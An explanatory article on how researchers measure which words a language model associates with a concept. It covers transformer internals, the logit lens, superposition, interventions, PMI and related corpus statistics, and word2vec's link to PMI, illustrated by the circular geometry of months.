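# Which words and concepts a language model associates with a given concept: methods of measurement and their limits

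## What it means for a language model to associate a word with a concept

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, until those probabilities fit a very large body of writing. The network learns links between words and between the things they stand for. For example, "hospital" becomes more likely in a sentence about a doctor. Researchers measure these links in several ways, most of which produce a ranked list of words for a given concept.

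A *concept* here means a notion that a person can name, such as "hospital" or "deception". Whether a model holds any such notion as a single unit is an open question. An *association* is a measured link between a concept and a word or another concept. Different methods produce ranked lists of associations that look much alike, but a list may describe the text that people wrote, the numbers inside the model, or the words that the model produces. Readers can easily mistake one kind of list for another.

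### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that process text in a stack of similar layers. A transformer first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small public model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each of the five words in "The doctor drove to the" is common enough to be a single token, while a rarer word such as "autoregressive" is split into pieces. Because a model's input and output consist only of tokens, lists of "associated words" often contain pieces of words.

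Each token has its own row of numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. In the largest version of GPT-2, each row has 1,600 numbers. Replacing each token with its row turns the fragment into five vectors, one per position. At this stage, the vector for the last "the" contains no information about the doctor.

That changes in the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stage through the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that at any depth:

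residual stream = token embedding + the outputs of all layers so far

A layer consists of attention heads and a feed-forward part, which most papers call the MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. A head can read from the stream at "doctor" and write to it at the last "the", which is how the final position gets any medical information. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, and its individual units are the model's *neurons*. An *activation* is the set of numbers the model computes at one layer and one position while processing a text. Activations change with every text, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training.

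After the last layer, the model uses the *unembedding matrix*, which has one row per token, to turn the final vector of 1,600 numbers into a score for each token. It first rescales the vector, a step that can mostly be ignored. It then multiplies the vector by each row, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is the token's *logit*, or raw score. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. After "The doctor drove to the", "hospital" should have one of the highest probabilities.

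Elhage, Nanda and colleagues also consider a model with all its layers removed, so that only the embedding and unembedding matrices connect the input token to the prediction. This model predicts the next token from the current one alone, so at best it approximates how often each token follows another in the training text. The same direct path exists in larger models, where it often seems to represent pairs that no general rule of grammar explains, such as "Barack" and "Obama". The weights along this path reflect associations in the text almost unaltered, but this is not guaranteed when there are layers between the two matrices.

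### Three senses of association

*Association in text* means that two words occur within the same stretch of text more often than they would by chance. A common measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which can be computed without a language model. It is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the two words occur together and how often they would if they were independent.

*Association in representations* means that two items have similar vectors inside the model. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

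*Association in outputs* means that activating the representation of one item raises the probability that the model produces the other.

All three probably hold for "doctor" and "hospital", which is why people switch between them without noticing. The three differ for "cemetery" and "graveyard". A writer usually picks one of the two words, so they seldom share a sentence, and counting how often they appear together gives a weak association. But both appear near "buried", "dead" and "funeral". An association through shared neighbours is called *second-order*, as opposed to direct.

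Islam and Inkpen (2006), in *Second Order Co-occurrence PMI for Determining the Semantic Similarity of Words*, built a measure of second-order association and demonstrated it on twelve short texts. Six contain "car", six contain "automobile", and none contains both, so the direct co-occurrence count is zero. Their method lists the words that occur within five places of each target word and finds two that are on both lists, "industry" and "recession". For each target word, it cubes the PMI between that word and each shared neighbour, which gives strong links more weight, and adds up the results. The sums are 44.3 for "automobile" and 22.4 for "car". Dividing these by the lengths of the two lists, 23 and 19 words, and adding the results gives a similarity of 3.1. About half of that score comes from "recession", which occurs exactly once near each target word, so the example does little more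 than show how the method works.

The real test used 100 million words of British English. The method picked the right synonym in 61 of 80 questions from the TOEFL, an English examination for foreign learners. An earlier method, which counted direct co-occurrence on web pages, got 59. The margin is small and the methods drew on different text, but the close scores suggest that in a large enough collection, synonyms appear together often enough for a direct count to find many of them. How seldom they share a passage also depends on how long a stretch of text one counts.

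Islam and Inkpen also distinguish *related* words from *similar* ones. Glass and water are related but not alike, while apple and orange are similar because both are fruit. Direct counts readily find related pairs, and comparing shared neighbours tends to find words that could replace each other. A list for "cemetery" could therefore reasonably begin with "buried" or "graveyard", depending on the method.

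A model can represent two words similarly but rarely output one right after the other. Training pushes "cemetery" and "graveyard" towards similar vectors because they fit the same contexts. For example, either could follow "They buried her in the". But right after "cemetery", the likely next tokens are a full stop or "gates", and hardly ever "graveyard".

The effect of a representation also depends on the task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in July 2026 that once "France" is active in a certain part of Claude's internal activity, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The same active concept leads to "Paris" under one question and "euro" under another, so a list of output words associated with "France" is incomplete without the prompts that produced them.

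### Reading any internal vector as a list of tokens

A language model normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the final vector in the residual stream. The matrix can also be applied to earlier vectors, because they all have the same length. For example, one can take the vector from layer 12 of 48, apply the matrix to it, and sort the tokens by logit. This method is called the *logit lens*. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) credits it to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who published it in 2020.

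For example, a toy model has three possible next tokens and a residual stream of two numbers, and its input is "They buried her in the". Halfway through the layers, the residual stream at the last position is (0, 1). The later layers add (1.2, −0.8), so the final vector is (1.2, 0.2). The output weights for "cemetery" are (2, 1), so its final logit is 2 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6. The other logits are calculated the same way.

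| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Logit halfway, (0, 1) | Logit at the end, (1.2, 0.2) | Logit after adding (2, 1) at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cemetery | (2, 1) | 1.0 (24%) | 2.6 (52%) | 7.6 (77%) |
| graveyard | (2, 0) | 0.0 (9%) | 2.4 (42%) | 6.4 (23%) |
| hospital | (0, 2) | 2.0 (67%) | 0.4 (6%) | 2.4 (under 1%) |

Halfway through the layers, the lens gives the list "hospital, cemetery, graveyard", and at the last layer it gives "cemetery, graveyard, hospital". Someone comparing the lists would say that the later layers moved the prediction from a building to another kind of place, and in this toy model they would be right.

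The last column shows the effect of adding the row for "cemetery", (2, 1), to the final vector. The rows for "cemetery" and "graveyard" are close neighbours, with a cosine of 0.89. The addition raises the logit of "graveyard" from 2.4 to 6.4, but its probability falls from 42% to 23% because the logit of "cemetery" rises more. If the final vector had been (0, 1), which makes "hospital" the most probable word, the same addition would have raised the probability of "graveyard" from 9% to 11%. Adding a word's row can therefore raise or lower the probability of a close neighbour, depending on which other words are probable.

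The logit lens can return sensible results from the middle of a real model mainly because layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. But a network could rotate its vectors between layers and undo the rotation at the end, which would leave its outputs unchanged while making the lens's intermediate results meaningless. A milder form of this problem occurs in real models. The 2023 paper on the tuned lens found that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seems to work, the way a model represents a given feature can drift between layers.

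The lens has two further limits, even without drift. First, it produces a sorted list of tokens for any vector of the right length, including a random one, so getting a list is no evidence that the vector has to do with words. Second, it captures only part of the information in the stream. Elhage and colleagues (2021) found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly involve a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, that the lens measures a vector's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers. For example, a representation of "this passage is sarcastic" might change every later word, even if the lens shows only a few meaningless tokens for it.

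### Superposition

In the toy model three tokens had to share two dimensions, so their rows could not all be at right angles. The *superposition hypothesis* holds that real models do this on a large scale, storing more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in very small networks that had to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra ones in overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. (With five directions spaced evenly round a circle, a feature at full strength registers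 at 0.31 on each of the two nearest.) Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so the interference does little harm. If this happens in language models, a single neuron takes part in many concepts. It will be *polysemantic*, responding to several seemingly unrelated things, and a list of words for it will mix words from several concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes it as very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones, and researchers still dispute whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, still regard interference as a central issue for explaining a model in general rather than one example at a time.

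### Correlation and intervention

A neuron may be active in nearly every passage that mentions a hospital, but that doesn't show that the model uses it to represent hospitals. The neuron may respond to something else that is common in those passages, such as formal prose about illness. Or it may respond to hospitals without the rest of the model using its output.

There is some evidence for both worries. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model from Google. Annotators read the passages that most strongly activated a given direction inside the model and wrote down what the direction stood for. Their answers were very different depending on which collection of text the passages came from. People can often find a plausible theme even for an arbitrary direction. Probes, small classifiers trained to detect a concept from activations,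 have a related weakness because they can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

In an *intervention*, a researcher changes an activation and observes what the model then does. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves an activation, and then runs it on "the capital of France is" with the saved activation in place of the original. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carries the difference between the two prompts, and the model uses it. The researcher could not establish that the model uses it by reading passages about Italy. Because both answers are cities, the swap cannot locate what makes the model answer with a city.

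The size of an activation is also a poor guide to its influence, so a method that ranks representations by size alone can rank influential ones low. According to Anthropic, the patterns in Claude that carry concepts like "France" are smaller in magnitude than other representations, but they causally mediate its performance on tasks that use those concepts flexibly. When its researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still interacted normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

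Interventions can also mislead. A large enough change puts the model into states that it never reaches on ordinary text, where it may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the concept. Adding a token's own unembedding row at the last layer, as in the toy example, raises that token's logit by construction, even in an untrained network. A fair test needs a comparison, such as adding a random direction of the same length. The evidence is stronger if the effect also appears in words other than the one whose logit the researcher directly raised.

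Interventions are still less common than tests of correlation. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) surveyed how researchers check the verbal labels they attach to neurons and other internal units. They list ten correlational studies, which test whether a label predicts when the unit is active, and three that change the unit and look at the output.

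## Counting which words occur together

The simplest way to measure association is to count which words appear near each other in a large body of text. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed this method as a cheaper alternative to asking people. Psychologists had measured associations by giving people a cue word and recording the word they wrote in response. Perhaps the most influential study of this kind, by Palermo and Jenkins in 1964, needed a few thousand people to cover 200 cue words.

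Church and Hanks used news stories from the Associated Press, an American news agency, including about 15 million words from 1987. For each pair of words, they counted how often the second followed the first within a window of five words. This width was a compromise, since a narrow window picks out fixed phrases such as "bread and butter" and a wide one picks out words linked more loosely by topic. Word order turned out to be informative. In the 1988 stories, for example, "doctors" came shortly before "nurses" 99 times and shortly after it only 10 times. They ignored pairs that occurred together five times or fewer.

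These are some of their results for "doctor" and "doctors", which they counted as separate words:

| First word | Second word | Times together | Count of first word | Count of second word | Score (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| honorary | doctor | 12 | 111 | 621 | 11.3 |
| doctors | dentists | 8 | 1,105 | 44 | 11.3 |
| doctors | nurses | 30 | 1,105 | 241 | 10.7 |
| doctors | treating | 8 | 1,105 | 154 | 9.4 |
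| doctor | bills | 25 | 621 | 1,407 | 8.7 |
| doctors | hospitals | 19 | 1,105 | 676 | 8.6 |
| doctor | with | 6 | 621 | 73,785 | 0.96 |
| a | doctors | 41 | 284,690 | 1,105 | 0.95 |

The people in the 1964 study most often answered "doctor" with "nurse", followed by "sick", "health", "medicine" and "hospital". The two lists overlap, but "honorary" is not among the eight most common human answers. That word probably scores so high because newspapers report honorary degrees. Church and Hanks acknowledged that some of their patterns might hold only for American journalism of 1987.

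### From a two-by-two table to a score

The score is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI). Suppose a researcher cuts a corpus into 1,000,000 windows. Words x and y each appear in 1,000 windows, and 100 windows contain both.

| | Contains y | Does not contain y | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains x | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Does not contain x | 900 | 998,100 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

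The probability that a random window contains x is p(x) = 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001, and p(y) is the same. If the words were independent, the proportion of windows with both would be p(x)p(y) = 0.000001, which is one window in the whole corpus. The actual proportion, p(x,y), is 0.0001, a hundred times higher. PMI is the logarithm of that ratio:

PMI = log2 [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] = log2 100 ≈ 6.6 bits

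Each additional bit doubles the ratio. A score of zero means the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and a negative score means less often.

Church and Hanks's own scores are 2 bits too high on this scale. Their five-word window leaves four places after a word where another word can occur, but their formula allows for only one. Subtracting 2 bits from every score leaves the ranking the same, but the score for "a" followed by "doctors" drops from 0.95 to about −1, which means the pair occurs less often than chance would predict. This makes sense, because "a" seldom comes before a plural.

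### The rare-word problem

Now suppose that two other words each occur in only one window of the same corpus, by coincidence the same one. Then p(x), p(y) and p(x,y) are all 0.000001, the ratio is 1,000,000, and the PMI is 19.9 bits, three times as high as for the pair that occurred together 100 times.

Coincidences like this are common in real text because most words in a vocabulary are rare. If 10,000 words each occur once, they form about 50 million pairs. If those words are scattered at random over a million windows, each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the same window, so about 50 pairs will get the top score of 19.9 bits by chance.

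One proposed remedy is *normalised PMI*, which divides the score by −log2 p(x,y), the highest PMI that a pair with that joint frequency can reach. Two words that occur only together therefore score exactly 1. In the example, the rare pair scores 19.9 / 19.9 = 1.0 and the common pair scores 6.6 / 13.3 = 0.5, so the rare pair still ranks higher. Normalising removes the advantage of rarity only when the pairs are equally exclusive, and when a pair occurs just once, its words often appear nowhere else by chance.

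Role and Nadif (2011), in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures*, found much the same in practice. They ranked 70,922 word pairs from the French Wikipedia by both measures, and the rankings were nearly identical. The ranking was very different with PMI³, a variant that cubes p(x,y) inside the logarithm and so gives frequent pairs relatively higher scores. For "football", plain PMI gave "midfielder", "midfielders", "cornerbacks" and "goalkeepers", while PMI³ gave "league", "clubs", "england" and "players". Both lists are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether one wants specialised or general words. The only justification for the cube is that it often works. PMI³ gives the two pairs in the example exactly the same score.

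Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, proposed a measure that takes the amount of evidence into account. The *log-likelihood ratio* compares how well two hypotheses explain the two-by-two table, one in which the words are independent and one in which they need not be. It can be written as a sum over the four cells of the table:

log-likelihood ratio = 2 × sum of [observed count × ln(observed count / expected count)]

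For the common pair, the cell with both words contributes 100 × ln(100 / 1) = 460.5. The two cells with only one of the words contribute −93.9 each, and the cell with neither contributes 99.0. The sum is 371.7, and doubling it gives 743. For the rare pair, the cell with both words contributes 1 × ln(1,000,000) = 13.8, and the cell with neither contributes 1.0. Doubling their sum gives about 30.

| Measure | Each word once, together once | Each word 1,000 times, together 100 times |
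| --- | --- | --- |
| PMI | 19.9 | 6.6 |
| Normalised PMI | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| PMI³ | −19.9 | −19.9 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 30 | 743 |

The log-likelihood ratio reverses the order because it multiplies each logarithm by a count. If the corpus were ten times larger with the same proportions, every PMI would be unchanged, but every log-likelihood ratio would be ten times larger. PMI estimates how strong a link is, while the log-likelihood ratio measures the evidence that the link exists.

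Dunning tested his measure on 31,777 words of financial text from a Swiss bank, looking for words that appeared next to each other more often than chance would predict. His top results included "the swiss", "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water". He compared this list with one from the chi-squared test, an older measure of whether two things are independent. Almost all the top pairs in the chi-squared list, including the misspelt "sees posibilities", occurred exactly once.

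PMI would have had the same trouble with this text. Calculated from Dunning's counts, PMI is 15.0 bits for a pair of words that each occur only once, such as "window frames", and 11.3 bits for "mineral water", which occurs ten times. It is only 2.6 bits for "the swiss", which the log-likelihood ratio ranks first. The log-likelihood ratio can thus rank a weak link between very common words above a strong link between less common ones, which is a weakness for anyone who wants a list of associated concepts.

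The log-likelihood ratio isn't entirely reliable for single coincidences either. In the example, a value of 30 corresponds to a probability of about one in 19 million in standard chi-squared tables, but the exact probability is one in a million. Moore (2004), in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, described the measure as still controversial and compared it with Fisher's exact test, which computes such probabilities exactly.

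### Positive PMI, minimum counts and smoothing

Most researchers keep PMI but modify it. *Positive PMI* replaces every negative score with zero. *Semantic Composition and Decomposition* (2014) cites earlier evidence that negative scores are not useful for building word vectors, which are in effect compressed tables of PMI scores. Church and Hanks had explained why negative scores are hard to measure. If two unrelated words each occur ten times per million words, they should occur together by chance once in 10 billion words. A corpus of 15 million words will almost certainly contain no such pair, whether the words are unrelated or occur together less often than chance would predict.

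The cost is that some real avoidance disappears. "Cemetery" and "graveyard", for example, might occur together less often than chance predicts, and positive PMI would then give them the same zero as two words with no relation at all. (Role and Nadif use the abbreviation "PPMI", the usual one for positive PMI, for a different formula.)

A minimum count removes the worst coincidences, but it only limits the bias toward rare words. In Church and Hanks's corpus, two words that each occurred six times, always together, would still score about 21 bits. Church and Hanks called their minimum "simple but arbitrary". A minimum also removes real associations of rare words, which may be the ones a researcher in a specialised field wants.

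*Smoothing* adjusts the counts instead of discarding them. A simple version adds one to both the observed and the expected count before taking the ratio. The rare pair from the example then has a ratio of about 2 / 1, or 1.0 bit, while the common pair has 101 / 2, or 5.7 bits. The common pair now ranks higher, as it should, and its well-supported score has hardly changed. But the added number is a choice, and a larger one pushes all the scores towards zero, especially those of rare pairs.

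### Ranked lists, heat maps and networks

The usual way to display the scores for one word is a ranked list, which can make small differences look important. In Role and Nadif's PMI list for "football", first-placed "midfielder" scores only slightly higher (5.58) than tenth-placed "defender" (5.27). The list also mixes association football (goalkeepers) with American football (cornerbacks), because PMI is a score for written words, and one written word can stand for several concepts.

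Cutting a list short can also exclude important words. Church and Hanks list 30 words that often follow "save" within the window. "Forests" ranks first, with a score of 9.5 based on only six occurrences. "From" ranks 26th, with a score of 4.4 based on 64 occurrences, so a top-ten list would omit it. Yet "save someone from something" is one of the verb's main patterns, and Church and Hanks found that many dictionaries had missed it.

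A heat map is a grid with one row and one column per word, where the colour of each cell shows the score for that pair of words. If the scores are positive PMI, a blank cell may mean that the two words never occurred together, that they did so about as often as expected by chance, or that they were removed for falling below a minimum count.

In a network, each word is a point, and a line joins two words whose score is above some cut-off. Church and Hanks's scores for "set" illustrate how much depends on the cut-off:

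| Pair | Times together | Score (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| set … up | 2,713 | 7.3 |
| set … off | 463 | 6.2 |
| set … out | 301 | 4.4 |
| set … in | 795 | 1.8 |
| set … on | 162 | 1.1 |
| set … about | 16 | −0.6 |

Church and Hanks suggested, as a very rough rule, that pairs with a mutual information score above 3 tend to be interesting. A network that links only pairs above 3 joins "set" to three words, and lowering the cut-off to 1 raises this to five. The higher cut-off removes "set in", which occurs more than twice as often as "set out". Both networks omit "set about", an ordinary English phrasal verb. The drawing can also mislead, because layout programs position words for legibility and may put two unlinked words side by side.

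### Counting in text that a model wrote

To compute any of these scores for a language model, a researcher samples many passages from the model, cuts them into windows and counts as before. The scores then measure association in the model's outputs, and they depend on the prompts and settings used to generate the passages. One of these settings is the *temperature*, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. At a temperature near zero, the model writes nearly the same passage every time, so a thousand samples from one prompt contain little more information than a single sample.

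This approach also needs a lot of text. If two words appear together in one of every 10,000 windows, a researcher needs about a million windows to see the pair 100 times.

Asking the model for associations directly takes fewer resources. *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024) describes a dataset built this way with Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each prompt contained a cue word and an instruction to write the first three words the model associates with it. The 12,282 cues came from a collection of human word associations, and each model received the prompt 100 times per cue, giving up to 300 answers per cue from each model. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) later used these answers to count how often each response followed each cue.

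These counts measure how often a model gives a word when asked for associations, which may differ from how often it uses the words together in other text. A model may answer "doctor" with "nurse" every time but seldom write the two words close together in a story. The prompt also contained an example, "sea" followed by "water, beach, sun", which may have steered the models towards common nouns. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) notes that an earlier comparison found less lexical diversity in models' associations than in people's. If the same three words make up all 300 answers, the counts give no information about weaker associations.

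### PMI from a model's own probabilities

Sampling is unnecessary when a researcher can see the probabilities that the model computes. Since p(x,y) equals p(x) times p(y|x), the probability of y given x, PMI can also be written as log p(y|x) − log p(y). A language model already computes probabilities of the form p(y|x), with the prompt as x and the next token as y. The researcher therefore runs the model on a prompt that mentions the concept and on a neutral one, and subtracts:

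score = log p(word | concept prompt) − log p(word | neutral prompt)

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, did this with BERT, which predicts blanked-out words in a sentence. To measure how strongly BERT associated "he" with "programmer", they took the probability it gave to "he" as the missing word in "___ is a programmer". They then blanked out "programmer" too and took the probability of "he" again. Their score was the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) adapted the score to models that predict the next token, using a neutral word in place of the second blank.

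In this example with invented probabilities, the concept is "doctor" and the concept prompt is "The doctor drove to the". One candidate for the neutral prompt is about a person, and the other is about a nurse.

| Next word | After "The doctor drove to the" | After "The person drove to the" | Score (bits) | After "The nurse drove to the" | Score (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hospital | 20% | 2% | 3.3 | 25% | −0.3 |
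| airport | 5% | 10% | −1.0 | 5% | 0.0 |
| clinic | 4% | 0.1% | 5.3 | 4% | 0.0 |
| store | 3% | 12% | −2.0 | 6% | −1.0 |
| morgue | 0.2% | 0.002% | 6.6 | 0.1% | 1.0 |

The raw probabilities give the list "hospital, airport, clinic, store, morgue". Subtracting the baseline for "person" changes the order to "morgue, clinic, hospital, airport, store". "Airport" and "store" now score below zero because people in general drive there more than doctors do. With "nurse" as the baseline, most of the medical associations disappear, since nurses share them. The score therefore measures what distinguishes the concept from whatever the neutral prompt contains.

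The rest of the sentence matters as much. "The doctor drove to the" can only produce places, and "The doctor was very" would produce adjectives. A list for "doctor" from a single prompt is mostly a list of words that fit at the end of that prompt. Grammar also affects the results. Kurita and colleagues found that many of their words made the template ungrammatical and lowered the probabilities, so they switched to a few common words such as "he", "she" and "flower".

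"Morgue" is at the top of the list for "person" because its score, like the PMI of a rare pair, has a very small number in the denominator. If the model's estimate of 0.002% is half what it should be, the score is one bit too high. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (2022) reports that the researchers abandoned a similar measure because the models gave inaccurate probabilities for rare words, which produced enormous ratios that outweighed the others.

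In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) subtracted a baseline for a different reason. They wanted GPT-3 to choose among given answers to a question, but an answer's raw probability is low if there are many other ways to express it. "Whirlpool bath" may be the right choice for someone who wants to submerge himself in water, but the model gives most of the probability to "bathtub". Comparing each answer with its own baseline reduces this effect. Association lists have the same problem, since "physician" can look weakly associated with a concept because "doctor" is usually used instead.

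The first baseline, the probability of an answer without any context, varied wildly. Its replacement was the probability of the answer after only the end of the question, which for "The bar closed because" was simply "because". Subtracting a baseline evidently doesn't always bring a score closer to the meaning. With the new baseline, the subtraction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33% to 58% on one set of science questions but lowered it from 74% to 63% on another.

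The score also differs mathematically from true PMI. In a corpus, p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over all the contexts in which y could appear, and the probability after one neutral prompt need not be close to any such average. This may have affected some of Kurita and colleagues' results. By their measure, BERT associated 88.5% of well-paid job titles more strongly with "he" than with "she", along with 80.0% of positive character traits and 78.9% of negative ones. A preference for "he" across such different lists suggests that the neutral sentence did not remove BERT's general preference for the word, so the figure for job titles may not be due only to a stereotype about jobs.

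Some companies do not let users see token probabilities, but users can still ask the model to state them. Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, tested such stated probabilities against human word associations. In the human data, 94% of people given the cue "shove" answered "push", while "push" made up 0.05% of the answers to all cues. The PMI is therefore log2(0.94 / 0.0005), or 10.9 bits (7.54 in natural logarithms, which the paper uses). Woodrow and Piech asked Claude Sonnet 4 for both probabilities, using several kinds of prompt, and checked whether its PMI estimates ranked 500 word pairs in the same order as the human data.

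The best prompt reached a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. But most of the variation in PMI in this dataset comes from how common each answer is overall, and ranking the pairs by that alone, using the true frequencies, gives a higher correlation of 0.86. When Woodrow and Piech scored only the estimates of how often people give an answer to a particular cue, the best prompt reached 0.45. Repetition did not help in a smaller test of 50 pairs. Ten runs of a simpler prompt agreed with one another at 0.86, but each agreed with the human data at only about 0.43, so a model can give stable associations that differ from people's.

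### What a corpus count leaves open about a trained model

Counts from a corpus may suggest what a model trained on similar text has learned, but training doesn't copy the counts into the model's weights. The model may fail to learn a pair of words that occurred only twice, however high the pair's PMI. It can also learn second-order associations, such as the similarity between "picture" and "photograph", which Church and Hanks noted that their score could not detect. Counts don't show whether the model uses an association when it answers a question. Further training, such as turning the model into a chatbot, can change its outputs while the original corpus stays the same.

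Scores also depend on the corpus. "Set off" scored 6.1 in a mainly British collection and 6.2 in the Associated Press stories, but Church and Hanks found other pairs whose scores differed more between the two corpora. If a model associates "doctor" with "honorary" and a researcher finds the same link in old news stories, the model may have learned it from similar stories or from something else. The researcher needs the model's training text to trace where the link came from.

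Developers of leading commercial models generally don't publish their training text. Woodrow and Piech therefore could not rule out that Claude's training text included the human word associations, in which case some of its answers would be recalled rather than estimated. When the training text is public, a researcher can count how often words occur together in it and check whether the more frequent pairs have stronger links inside the model. The result is still only a correlation. To show that particular passages caused a link, the researcher would have to retrain the model without them.

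## Months of the year: how word counts shape a model's internal geometry

For a large language model, the connection between counts and learned links is usually only a correlation. Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, is simple enough that one can derive its links from the counts. It reads a large body of text and gives every word a *word vector*, a fixed list of a few hundred numbers. Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) that training brings these vectors closer to reproducing a table of PMI scores, the measure that Church and Hanks had computed directly from counts.

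### How word2vec arrives at PMI

Levy and Goldberg analysed skip-gram with negative sampling, a widely used version of word2vec. It gives every word two vectors, a word vector for when the word is at the centre of the window and a context vector for when it is a neighbour. For each real pair of centre word and neighbour in the text, the program creates *k* false pairs by keeping the centre word and picking neighbours at random, in proportion to how common they are. For every pair, real or false, it multiplies the word vector by the context vector, number by number, and adds up the products to get a total, x. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns x into an estimated probability that the pair is real. Training adjusts the vectors to make these estimates as accurate as possible.

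Suppose a corpus yields 1,000,000 pairs. "Doctor" is the centre word in 1,000 of them, "hospital" is the neighbour in 1,000, and the two form a pair 100 times. With k = 5, the derivation has four steps:

1. The text supplies 100 real pairs of "doctor" and "hospital".
2. The program makes five false pairs for each of the 1,000 real pairs centred on "doctor". One random neighbour in 1,000 is "hospital", so about 5 of these 5,000 false pairs also consist of "doctor" and "hospital".
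3. The part of the training objective that depends on x is therefore 100 × ln σ(x) + 5 × ln σ(−x).
4. This is highest where its slope is zero, which is where 100 × σ(−x) = 5 × σ(x). Since σ(x) / σ(−x) equals e^x, the best value of e^x is 100 / 5 = 20, and x is ln 20, or 3.0.

The PMI of this pair in natural logarithms is ln 100, or 4.6. Subtracting ln 5, or 1.6, gives 3.0 again. This works for any pair, because the number of false pairs is always k times the number that chance would produce:

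word vector · context vector = PMI − log k

The result requires vectors with enough dimensions, because step 4 picks the best x for each pair without regard to the others. With 25,000 words, the table has 625 million cells, while two sets of 300-number vectors contain 15 million numbers, so real vectors generally can't give every pair its best x. Training must also reach the exact optimum, which is impossible for a pair that never occurs because its optimum is minus infinity. The released program also picks rare words as false neighbours somewhat more often than their frequency warrants, which changes the formula slightly.

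The formula relates a word vector to a context vector, but a list of a word's "nearest neighbours" normally comes from comparing word vectors with each other. Two word vectors are similar when the words have similar PMI scores with many contexts, so the list shows second-order association, like that between "cemetery" and "graveyard".

When there are too few dimensions to fit every cell, the vectors keep the broad patterns in the table and lose the detail. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) used this fact to predict what the vectors of related words look like in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They replaced PMI with a score that is close to PMI near zero but stays between −2 and 2. If r is the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrence, the score is 2(r − 1) / (r + 1). A pair with a ratio of 100 scores 1.96, and a pair that co-occurred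 once by chance, with a ratio of 1,000,000, scores 2.00, so the new score removes nearly all of the advantage that PMI gives to rare words.

### Why the months form a circle

Other researchers had already found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues attribute the circle to how often two months occur together in text, which depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. For example, March occurs with April about as often as September occurs with October.

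The four seasons make a smaller example. Suppose a season scores 1.0 with itself, 0.4 with the seasons on either side and 0 with the opposite season. These vectors reproduce the scores:

| Season | Shared | Circle, first axis | Circle, second axis | Alternating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0.67 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.22 |
| Summer | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
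| Autumn | 0.67 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.22 |

For winter and spring, the product is 0.67 × 0.67 + 0 + 0 − 0.22 × 0.22, which is 0.40. The first number is the same for every season, so it makes no difference to a plot. The two middle numbers place the seasons at four points on a circle. The last number raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle, like a Pringles crisp. The months have the same shape in three dimensions.

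The circle comes from a symmetry in the table of scores, which stays the same if one renames winter as spring, spring as summer and so on. The vectors must therefore keep the same products when every season moves one place along, as they do when evenly spaced points on a circle rotate. For twelve months, the possible patterns are waves that complete one to six full cycles a year. All but the fastest come in pairs, a sine and a cosine, and each pair traces a loop.

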